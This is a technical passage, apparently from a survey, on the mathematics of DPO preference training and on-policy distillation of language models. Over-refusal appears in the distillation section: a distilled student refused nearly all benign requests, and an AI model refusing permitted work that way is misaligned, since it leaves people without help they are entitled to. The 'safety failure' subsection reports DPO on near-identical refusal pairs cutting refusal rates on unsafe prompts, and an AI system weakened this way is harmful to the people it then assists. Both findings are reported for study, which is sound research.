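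Choi and colleagues combined the preference term with ordinary distillation. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a student distilled without the harness succeeded 43.1% of the time. Including the harness in distillation raised this only to 43.5%, while adding the preference term raised it to 57.4%.

The comparison covers only the actions, because comparing whole responses would include every other difference between the sources. In a constructed example, changing the reasoning in the rejected responses while keeping the action probabilities the same lowered the optimal student's probability of one action from 0.80 to 0.39.

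The result also depends on whether the loss uses a reference model. If both sources choose one action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the pairs favor neither action on average. DPO then produces a model that matches the reference model, but the same loss without a reference model gives each action a probability of 0.5.

### Distillation as reinforcement learning

The connection also runs from distillation to rewards. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, add and subtract $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the reverse-KL objective:

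$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The right-hand side is KL-penalised reinforcement learning with the teacher's implicit reward and $\beta=1$. Any model can serve as the reference, because its probabilities cancel. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives the result for any $\beta$. If the reward is a policy's implicit reward at that $\beta$, the objective equals $-\beta$ times the reverse KL to that policy, plus a constant.

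Yang and colleagues then multiply the reward by a factor $\lambda$, in a method they call generalised on-policy distillation (G-OPD). Its optimum is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\lambda$, the same as that of DPO on teacher–student pairs with $\beta=1/\lambda$. The resulting student lies between the reference model and the teacher when $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and is farther from the reference model than the teacher is when $\lambda$ is above 1. In the A, B, C example, $\lambda=1.25$ raises the probability of C from the teacher's 0.50 to 0.75. When $\lambda$ differs from 1, the reference model no longer cancels, so the choice of reference model affects the target.

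They tested this on Qwen3-4B, with teachers made by training the same model on mathematics or programming with reinforcement learning. The scores are average accuracies:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Distillation, $\lambda=1$ | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Distillation, $\lambda=1.25$ | 48.0% | 62.1% |

More training alone does not explain the gain in mathematics, since another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher only to 46.9%. Scaling also beat ordinary distillation by 2.3 and 2.7 points with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and smaller students. In a test with a smaller teacher, scaling worked better with the teacher's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning as the reference than with the student as the reference.

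However, $\lambda=1.5$ could make training unstable and lower the scores, and responses grew longer as $\lambda$ rose. By the formula above, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ on teacher–student pairs has the same optimum as $\lambda=10$. DPO is usable at this setting, which suggests that training normally ends far from the optimum.

Later tests of scaling past 1 are less favourable. Fang, Wang and Pei (2026), in *D²-OPD*, compared it with ordinary distillation on three pairs of Qwen3 models. It raised average mathematics scores from 27.6% to 32.1% on the first pair and from 14.2% to 20.0% on the second, but lowered them from 38.9% to 33.8% on the third. They argue that a fixed $\lambda$ multiplies log-ratios whose size varies by position, so the target can put a lot of probability on tokens that the teacher rarely predicts. Their method limits the target's KL divergence from the teacher at every position,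 combines two reference models and trains with forward KL. It scored 47.2%, 22.3% and 46.3%. On the first pair, removing the hard limit lowered its score to 43.3%, and removing the extrapolation lowered it to 34.2%. Extrapolating beyond the teacher therefore helped there even without the hard limit, which added a smaller gain.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, found that students trained with a scaled reward ended below their teachers on all four model pairs. They point to noise in the sampled-token estimate. Part of the estimate's variance grows with $(\lambda-1)^2$ and generally remains when the student matches the teacher. Extrapolating the models' internal states, which doesn't involve this sampling, brought students close to or above their teachers.

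### Preference training as distillation

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlignDistil*, use the identity to turn preference training into token-level distillation. They first train a model with DPO, using the coefficient $\beta_0$, and then use its implicit reward in the KL-penalised objective with coefficient $\beta$. The result is a target for each position, with logits

$$z^*=\frac{\beta_0}{\beta}\,z_{\text{DPO}}+\Big(1-\frac{\beta_0}{\beta}\Big)z_{\text{ref}}.$$

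If the two coefficients are equal, the target is the DPO model and the second stage adds nothing. If $\beta$ is smaller, the target lies beyond the DPO model, as with $\lambda>1$.

The two objectives are exactly equivalent only when the coefficients $\beta_0$ and $\beta$ are equal, though Zhang and colleagues present them as equivalent. Otherwise, softmax divides the target at each position by a number that depends on the preceding text, which the policy can influence. Suppose two opening tokens are equally likely under both models. The models agree on what follows the first token, but after the second, the reference model gives two endings probabilities of 0.5 each and the DPO model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. With $\beta_0/\beta=2$, reinforcement learning over whole responses would choose the second opening 66% of the time, because a high reward can follow it, while the token-level target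 keeps it at 50%. The same difference arises in G-OPD when an update credits each token only with its own log-ratio.

The practical method departs further from the theorem. Zhang and colleagues train a second DPO model with the preference labels swapped and move the target away from it, with larger shifts at positions where the two models disagree strongly. The contrast between these models correctly identified the preferred response in 71.3% of held-out pairs, compared with 69.5% for the ordinary DPO reward and 71.2% for a separate reward model.

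With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, DPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2. On-policy AlignDistil reached 19.5%, and a version trained on the dataset's preferred responses reached 21.2%. Lowering DPO's $\beta$ to 0.01 gave only 14.1%, so a more distant target alone does not explain AlignDistil's gain. But with the older Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the same change raised DPO's win rate from 6.4% to 10.7%, not far below the 12.9% of on-policy AlignDistil.

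### Assumptions that fail in practice

DPO has a finite optimum only if there are enough pairs for each response to both win and lose. In the example, C loses to A or B in only 0.5% of teacher–student pairs. In a sample of 200 pairs, C has a 37% chance of never losing, in which case the DPO loss keeps falling as C's probability approaches 1. Real responses are hundreds of tokens long and rarely occur twice, so almost every response in a dataset is always chosen or always rejected. A flexible enough model could keep lowering the loss on such data indefinitely. The resulting model depends on when training stops and how it generalises from one response to another, and limited capacity also makes it differ from the formula.

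Filtering can have a similar effect. Choi and colleagues note that once a check has removed every pair in which an invalid action is chosen, that action appears only as the rejected option in the remaining pairs, so widening the margin always lowers the loss on those pairs.

The formulas also depend on ratios of very small probabilities. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* points out that the implicit reward is undefined where the reference model gives a response no probability and poorly calibrated where it gives very little. If an estimate of $P_-(y)$ is half the true value, the ratio doubles. The optimum raises this factor of two to the power $1/\beta$, so at $\beta=0.1$ the response's weight is 1,024 times too large.

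Distillation does not raise ratios to a power, but its guarantee also assumes unlimited text. A student that writes C in one of every hundred one-token responses will seldom write a long response that depends on several such choices. If five choices each have a probability of 0.01, the student makes all five about once in ten billion attempts. On-policy training would then almost never reach the text that follows those choices, so the student would get almost no training on the teacher's probabilities there.

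## How a preference loss can improve while the model gets worse

A developer who trains a model on preferences wants it to write better responses. If $u(x,y)$ measures how much the developer wants response $y$ to prompt $x$, the goal is a high value of

$$G(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[u(x,y)\big],$$

which is an average over the model's own responses. The DPO loss is a surrogate objective, meaning a loss that training minimises in place of the goal. It depends only on the margins of the pairs in the dataset, so it can fall while $G$ falls too.

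In the A, B, C example, take a single pair with B chosen over A, $\beta=1$ and the student as the reference model. Suppose training lowers B from 0.29 to 0.20 and A from 0.70 to 0.05. The margin is now

$$\log\frac{0.20}{0.29}-\log\frac{0.05}{0.70}\approx 2.3,$$

and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.1, although the model writes the chosen response less often than before. The freed probability goes to C, which rises from 0.01 to 0.75. The loss has no term for C, so it would be just as low if C were dangerous advice.

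### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *likelihood displacement* for this fall in the chosen response's probability. The paper calls it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

A single pair could not cause displacement if training adjusted every logit freely, because each update would raise the chosen response's logit and lower the rejected one's. But a language model computes its logits from shared parameters. Each token $z$ has a vector $W_z$, called its unembedding, and its logit is the inner product of $W_z$ with a hidden vector that represents the text so far. To widen the margin between two single-token responses, training moves the hidden vector in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$. The logit of every token then changes in proportion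 to

$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle.$$

(Training changes the unembeddings as well, which this simplified account ignores.)

Suppose A, B and C are "Never", "No" and "Yes", with the invented unembeddings (3, 0), (2, 1) and (−2, 1). The first coordinate measures how negative the word is, and the second how plain it is. The direction from "Never" to "No" is (−1, 1), which is less negative and plainer, and "Yes" lies further along it. For every 1 that the logit of "No" falls, that of "Never" falls by 3 and that of "Yes" rises by 3:

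| Margin | Loss | "Never" (rejected) | "No" (chosen) | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 2.34 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

The chosen response gains probability at first and then loses it to its opposite, while the loss falls throughout.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models, training each on one prompt with single-token responses. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained. Some falls were harmless. When Llama learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains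 went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

The timing in the table may explain an apparent conflict with later work. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one update on one pair raises the probability of the chosen response and of responses similar in meaning. Displacement appeared once updates from many pairs interfered with one another. A single update cannot show a reversal that comes later in training, so this result does not rule out displacement from longer training on one pair.

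For longer responses, the hidden vectors along each response matter too. Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure from them, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With $H^+$ and $H^-$ as the sums of the hidden vectors along the chosen and rejected responses,

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2.$$

They sorted the pairs in a public dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The chosen responses' log-probability rose in groups with low scores and fell further as the group's score increased. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

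### A safety failure

Preference pairs often contain two similar responses when a developer refines behaviour that a model already has. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal was the only behaviour being trained, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain these drops.

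Displacement does not always do harm, however. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument that some fall is inevitable. If the chosen responses follow the reference model's distribution, which is roughly the case after fine-tuning on them, then the average change in their log-probability is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0.$$

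Any change to the model lowers this average, even one that improves the model. So a developer who sees the average fall has to sample from the model to find out which responses have become more likely.

### The push against rejected responses

Later work traces much of the damage to the rejected response. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$. As that probability approaches zero, equal absolute reductions widen the margin by increasing amounts, and the loss can approach its minimum regardless of how the chosen response's probability changes. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports this pattern on reasoning problems, where the implicit reward of rejected answers dropped sharply late in DPO training while that of correct answers stopped growing.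 This is especially a problem for reasoning because a model needs to produce the correct answer and gains little from avoiding one specific wrong answer.

Pushing down an unlikely response also affects responses outside the pair, through what *MaPPO* calls the squeezing effect. Lowering the log-probability of one token by gradient descent raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the likeliest token gains most. Take one step of size 1 on the logits in the A, B, C example:

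| Response pushed down | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| A | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.002 |

Pushing down A, the most likely response, raises B's probability. Pushing down C, which the student hardly ever wrote, makes A even more dominant and lowers B's probability by a quarter. If the chosen token were at the same position, pushing it up would cancel these side effects on the other logits. In long responses, the chosen and rejected tokens soon follow different text, so the side effects no longer cancel. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the same concentration on confident outputs, as well as disproportionate suppression of already unlikely responses, which it addresses by pushing them down less.

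A few tokens may account for much of the fall in the probability of chosen responses. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) examined the implicit reward of each token and found that a significant part of the fall came from outlier tokens whose probability had collapsed. Adding a regularisation term for low-probability tokens kept the chosen responses about as likely as before training.

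### Keeping the chosen response likely

The simplest repair adds the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss, with a weight $\alpha$. The total upward weight on the chosen response's log-probability is then

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)+\alpha.$$

Cho and colleagues object that this is hard to tune. With the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the SFT part is at least ten times as large as the DPO part. As the margin grows, the DPO part shrinks and the SFT part stays constant, so training increasingly resembles plain imitation. In their two-response example, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 did not fix DPO's problem, 1 worked well, and 10 moved the model far from the reference.

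DPO-Positive (DPOP) instead subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. It discourages displacement, but Cho and colleagues note that sending the rejected response's probability to zero still minimises the loss. Their own method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the margin with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^-\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x).$$

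The mixture cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)$, which limits how much suppressing the rejected response can lower the loss. For a single pair whose loss never rises during training, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability. With $\lambda=0.5$, when B falls from 0.29 to 0.20, the loss would fall only to 0.57 instead of 0.1. That would still be an improvement in the loss, though, and with many pairs the average loss can fall while the chosen response in an individual pair drops below the $1-\lambda$ bound.

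In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) change the penalty for diverging from the reference model. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed objective whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as any response in it, the optimum of that objective leaves every response in the dataset with at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. Their replacement, SquaredPO, removes this particular cause of displacement. It scores a response by $\beta(\log t)/t$ instead of $\beta\log t$, where $t=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. On a summarisation task, it reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

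This score has a drawback for training in rare behaviour because it peaks at $t=e$. If C is the chosen response and starts with a probability of 0.01, its score is highest at a probability of 0.027, and making C more likely than that lowers its score.

One remedy is to remove the harmful pairs and leave the loss unchanged. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO on those pairs raised refusal rates more than DPO with an added SFT term did on the full dataset. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but with more than that the refusal rates fell again, so this remedy discards most of the data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that similar or noisy pairs may still contain useful information, even if a margin-based loss extracts it poorly.

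### Rewards that the model cannot represent

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can take the form of any distribution over responses. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so it cannot represent every reward as a log-ratio. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO does in that case. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $p_r(y\succ y')=\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$ the preference probabilities that a reward $r$ implies, and $n_{y,y'}$ the number of times the dataset compares $y$ with $y'$. With unlimited, correctly generated data, DPO finds

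$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{y,y'}n_{y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{r^*}(y\succ y')\,\|\,p_r(y\succ y')\big),$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of implicit rewards that the model can express. If $r^*$ is in this set, every term can be zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise DPO has to compromise between pairs, and the pairs that the dataset compares most often count for most. In geometric terms, it projects the true reward onto $\mathcal R$, and the counts determine where the projection lands.

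The example has three responses, here called P, Q and S, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has one parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely, and can only make P more likely by making Q less likely.

Suppose the dataset compares only P with S. P's reward is higher by 1, so P wins 73% of the comparisons. The model's margin for this pair is $\beta\theta$, so with $\beta=1$ DPO fits the data perfectly at $\theta=1$. But this also pushes down Q, the best response. With $\beta=1$, different comparisons lead to these models:

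| Training | P | Q | S | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, only P against S | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, only P against Q | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Penalised reinforcement learning on the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

In the second row, DPO has reversed the true preference for Q over P and lowered the average reward below that of the starting model. This failure is not caused by noise, a shortage of data or incomplete optimisation. Gopalan and colleagues show that it persists even if the dataset contains a few comparisons of the other pairs. Reinforcement learning with the same one-parameter model avoids the failure because it maximises the average reward of the model's own responses. However, it needs an accurate reward for Q, which a dataset without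 Q cannot supply.

Their fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response to absorb the part of the reward that the model cannot express. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes that would not affect the result of reinforcement learning near the starting model. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions in many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. With training pairs from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These large gains do not prove that limited capacity caused DPO's lower accuracy, since the added numbers may also absorb labelling errors that DPO would have fitted.

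A model of any size may also be unable to represent the preferences. DPO assigns each response one score, so the log-odds of preferring P to S must equal the log-odds of preferring P to Q plus the log-odds of preferring Q to S. If judges prefer P to Q 60% of the time and Q to S 70% of the time, DPO can fit their preferences exactly only if they prefer P to S 78% of the time. Real judges may prefer P to S at a different rate, even if the majority consistently ranks P above Q and Q above S. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how far preferences depart from this rule, and proves that a larger model reduces the error from limited capacity but not the error from this departure. Pairs labelled by source avoid the problem, because one score per response fits all their win rates.

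### Scores that grow without limit

If no response in the dataset both wins and loses, the DPO loss has no finite optimum. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for any $\beta$, if no response occurs in more than one pair, a sufficiently flexible model minimises the loss once every rejected response has a probability of zero and every chosen one has a probability above zero, however small. A model that gives B a probability of 0.001, A one in a billion and C 0.999 has a loss of less than one in a million.

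Fisch and colleagues also found that, in a toy model that ignores word order, the displaced probability went to sequences that repeated the word most over-represented in the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Displacement was faster when the two responses were similar. This makes early stopping hard to use as a remedy, because training that stops soon enough for similar pairs may have barely begun to fit the others.

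The coefficient $\beta$ affects how quickly training approaches this limit, but not the limit itself. It also doesn't reliably control how far the model moves. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* reports that a Qwen3 model moved furthest from its reference at $\beta=0.002$, with a KL divergence of 0.83 per token, compared with 0.54 at $\beta=0.01$. At the smallest values of $\beta$, the model barely moved, because $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient. Loss values can't be compared across settings of $\beta$, because the loss depends only on $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds. Some runs ended up several times further from the reference than others with nearly identical loss curves.

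Reward-model distillation replaces the label with a finite target. Fisch and colleagues train an explicit reward model on the preferences and then fit the policy's margin $m_\theta$ for two responses to the difference $\Delta r$ between their scores:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}=\mathbb E\big[(m_\theta-\Delta r)^2\big].$$

A cautious variant uses several reward models and adds a forward KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference.

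The method was tested on summaries, using training pairs selected so that the longer summary won in anywhere from 20% to 80% of them. A separate reward model that moderately favoured longer summaries scored the results. When the training pairs favoured shorter summaries or neither length, all the variants with distillation beat DPO, and the variant with several reward models generally did best. On a dialogue dataset without such a bias, the gain was small, with the several-model variant winning 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and losing 46.9%. Distillation therefore helps mainly when the preference data are misleading.

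The repair also depends on the reward model. Razin and colleagues found that, after the same training, explicit reward models did better than implicit ones on new chat responses but worse on mathematics and code. Displacement can also still happen with a finite target. If the scores of B and A differ by 2.3, the model with A, B and C at 0.05, 0.20 and 0.75 fits that target almost exactly. Only pairs that include C can rule it out, and the proof that distillation reaches the right policy assumes that the data cover every possible pair of responses.

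### Low loss and wrong rankings

A model's DPO loss can fall while the model still gives many rejected responses a higher probability than the chosen ones. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which the chosen response is at least as likely as the rejected one. Well-known preference-trained models scored below 60% on most datasets. Chen and colleagues also trained three models with DPO. When the loss on held-out pairs was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from wider margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

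They derived the exact loss needed to correct a pair. If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is higher by $c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when

$$-\log\sigma(m_\theta)\le-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

For the preference of C over A in the running example, $c$ is 4.2, so with $\beta=1$ the loss has to fall to 0.014 before the student stops preferring A. A student that gives A a probability of 0.50 and C a probability of 0.15 has a loss of only 0.05 on this pair, yet it still prefers A. Small differences per token add up in long responses, so $c$ can be large. If $c=50$, the loss has to fall below 0.007 even at $\beta=0.1$.

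Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, use the term "undesirable solution space" for the policies that have improved on the reference model but still rank a pair wrongly. They show that the best policy under the KL-penalised objective ranks a pair correctly only if the reward difference divided by $\beta$ exceeds $c$. If C's reward is higher than A's by 1, $\beta$ must be below 0.24. They conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives when this condition fails, but their own formula implies that the RLHF optimum then ranks the pair wrongly too. With Bradley–Terry labels and a flexible enough policy, DPO has the same optimum, so the wrong ranking comes from the strength of the KL penalty. They propose adding a constraint that favours policies that rank the chosen response first.

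Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ranking accuracy is an imperfect goal. A model can assign a long, careful answer a lower probability than a short, bad one because the long answer has more tokens. When Chen and colleagues tracked a 2.8-billion-parameter model during DPO, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

Wills and colleagues identify what a low loss does guarantee. Let $P$ be the share of comparisons in which training has moved the odds towards the preferred response, relative to the reference model, and $P^*$ the highest share possible given disagreement among judges. If $\mathcal L^*$ is the lowest loss that any predictor of the preferences could reach, then

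$$P^*-P\le\sqrt{2(\mathcal L-\mathcal L^*)}.$$

A loss within 0.01 of the minimum guarantees a share within 14 percentage points of the best. This guarantee applies only to responses like those in the dataset, and the trained model may write very different ones.

### Fresh samples

Sampling new responses during training addresses this mismatch. If C's probability has risen to 0.75, most new responses will be C, and a judge can reject it if it is bad. The problem would never show up in a fixed dataset of A and B. The DICE experiments support this approach. Training with new pairs improved Zephyr-7B, while further DPO on the original pairs made it much worse.

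But responses sampled from the model itself can also form pairs similar enough to cause displacement. The refusal experiment used responses sampled from each model just before training, and most of the pairs were two refusals. Sampling again later would have revealed the harmful answers only after they had started to become more common.

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate. They recommend choosing the checkpoint with the highest win rate instead of the lowest loss. In theory, training directly on the win rate, as reinforcement learning can, would remove the mismatch. In their experiments, such methods did worse than the theory suggests because they were hard to optimise, and optimisation success mattered more than the choice of win-rate objective.

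## How token-level matching can miss the goal

Distillation also minimises a surrogate objective. A student that matched the teacher exactly would write equally good responses, but real students match it only approximately, and lowering the divergence doesn't guarantee that their responses improve. One reason is that the usual update ignores how a token affects the rest of the response. Another is that the teacher's probabilities only measure how plausible a token is after the student's text, even if that text already contains a mistake.

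### The terms for later tokens

For a response that the student wrote, let

$$r_l=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,y_{<l})}{\pi_T(y_l\mid x,y_{<l})},\qquad s_l=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,y_{<l}).$$

The log-ratio $r_l$ is positive if the student gives the token a higher probability than the teacher does, and $s_l$ is the change in parameters that makes the token more likely. The gradient of the whole-response reverse KL is

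$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(r_l+\sum_{k>l}r_k\Big)s_l\Big].$$

Log-ratios from before position $l$ drop out because that text is already fixed when the student draws $y_l$, and $s_l$ averages to zero over the tokens the student could draw. Later log-ratios remain because $y_l$ influences what the student writes next.

Token-level training keeps $r_l s_l$ and drops the sum over later positions $k>l$, which MiniLLM keeps. The token-level update is correct on average for the divergence at each position with the preceding text held fixed, but it is biased for the divergence between whole responses. According to *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), token-level forward KL on the student's text doesn't produce even part of the gradient of any existing whole-response divergence, since the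 whole-response forward KL averages over the teacher's text.

Developers accept the bias because the later terms are noisy. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, compare worst-case variances. If every $|r_l|$ is at most $R$ and every $s_l$ has length at most $S$, the token-level estimate adds up $L$ products of size at most $RS$, so its variance is at most $L^2R^2S^2$. The whole-response estimate combines every log-ratio with every $s_l$, which raises the bound to $L^4R^2S^2$. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the second bound is a million times the first. The actual variances may be far lower than these bounds.

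To test the trade-off, Fu and colleagues multiplied each later log-ratio by $\gamma^{k-l}$, so that $\gamma=0$ gives the token-level estimate and $\gamma=1$ the whole-response one. They trained a small network to move a point along a line towards a target, in two mirror-image tasks with separate teachers. With $\gamma=0$, the point moved towards the target in both tasks in all three runs. With $\gamma=1$, it often drifted away and settled in the wrong place, and in several runs the variance stayed at least ten times higher than with small $\gamma$. Intermediate values gave results in between. But *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* points out that a $\gamma$ below 1 also changes the average direction of the update. Subtracting an average score at each position, as vOPD does, reduces noise without changing that direction.

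### A pull towards agreement

The later terms also have a systematic effect, which would remain even with unlimited samples. Write $m(v)$ for the reverse KL between the student's and the teacher's continuations after token $v$. Strauss and colleagues prove that, at each position, the whole-response gradient equals the gradient of a token-level reverse KL towards an altered teacher:

$$\bar\pi_T(v)\;\propto\;\pi_T(v)\,e^{-m(v)}.$$

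Suppose the teacher gives first token $a$ a probability of 0.9 and first token $b$ a probability of 0.1, and the later mismatch is 3 nats after $a$ and 0 after $b$. The altered teacher multiplies each probability by $e^{-\text{mismatch}}$, which gives weights of $0.9\,e^{-3}\approx0.045$ for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$. Its probability for $b$ is therefore $0.1/0.145$, or about 69%. If the student starts at 50% for each token, token-level training makes $a$ more likely, while whole-response training makes $b$ more likely, even though the original teacher produces $a$ nine times as often.

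Strauss and colleagues call this the future agreement bias. It fades as the student learns to continue after *a*. The effective target for *b* is 23% when the mismatch is down to 1 nat, and 10% when the mismatch is gone. But a student that mostly writes *b* gets little practice at continuing after *a*. In whole-response training, the student therefore tends to learn the later tokens of a response before the earlier ones.

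In the worst case, whole-response training takes far longer than token-level training. Strauss and colleagues analysed a task in which the student must turn left $L$ times through a binary tree. The teacher almost always turns left, but after a wrong first turn it chooses at random, as the untrained student does everywhere. Student and teacher therefore agree completely after the wrong turn, while their mismatch after the correct one grows with $L^2$. A single whole-response update makes the student take the wrong turn almost every time. Recovery then needs a number of updates exponential in $L^2$, whereas token-level training needs on the order of $L\ln L$ updates. The proof assumes freely adjustable logits, but a small Transformer showed the same pattern on a tree of depth 15.

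The bias also affected refusals in a trained language model. Strauss and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B on 6,000 prompts, half of them harmful requests and half benign. The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests. After whole-response distillation the student refused nearly all of them, whereas token-level distillation moved its refusal rates towards the teacher's on both kinds of request. The over-refusal also appeared with a pair of Gemma 3 models. Refusals are short and formulaic, so once one has begun the student's and teacher's predictions differ little, while a helpful answer can continue in many ways. The same mechanism may explain why MiniLLM needed safeguards against short and repetitive output, since a response that ends early has no later tokens on which the models can differ.

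### When the later terms help

A bias towards easy continuations is useful if they lead to good answers. In another experiment with the same two Qwen3 models, each prompt gave an arithmetic problem that the model could work out itself or solve by calling a calculator. The prompt stated a preference for working it out, and the teacher called the calculator in only 7.2% of its responses. Whole-response distillation led the student to call it for nearly every problem, because both models complete such a call in the same way once it has started. The student became almost perfectly accurate, surpassing the teacher. Token-level distillation matched the teacher's calculator use more closely but left the student much less accurate.

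So the bias helps when a task has several solutions and the student can already carry out one of them much as the teacher would. The advantage may be temporary, because the whole-response loss is still lowest when the student matches the teacher. A student that can match the teacher should eventually call the calculator about as rarely as the teacher does, so keeping the benefit depends on stopping training early.

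When the student can't match the teacher, the later terms also change where training ends. In the example with tokens a and b, if the student is too small ever to reduce the 3-nat mismatch after a, copying the teacher's first-token probabilities gives a whole-response reverse KL of $0.9\times3=2.7$ nats. Writing b 69% of the time lowers it to its minimum of 1.93 nats. This may be the better policy if the student would otherwise keep starting arguments that it can't finish. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) constructs a two-step task with a restricted student, in which the token-level update converges to an average reward of 1/3 and the full gradient to 2/5.

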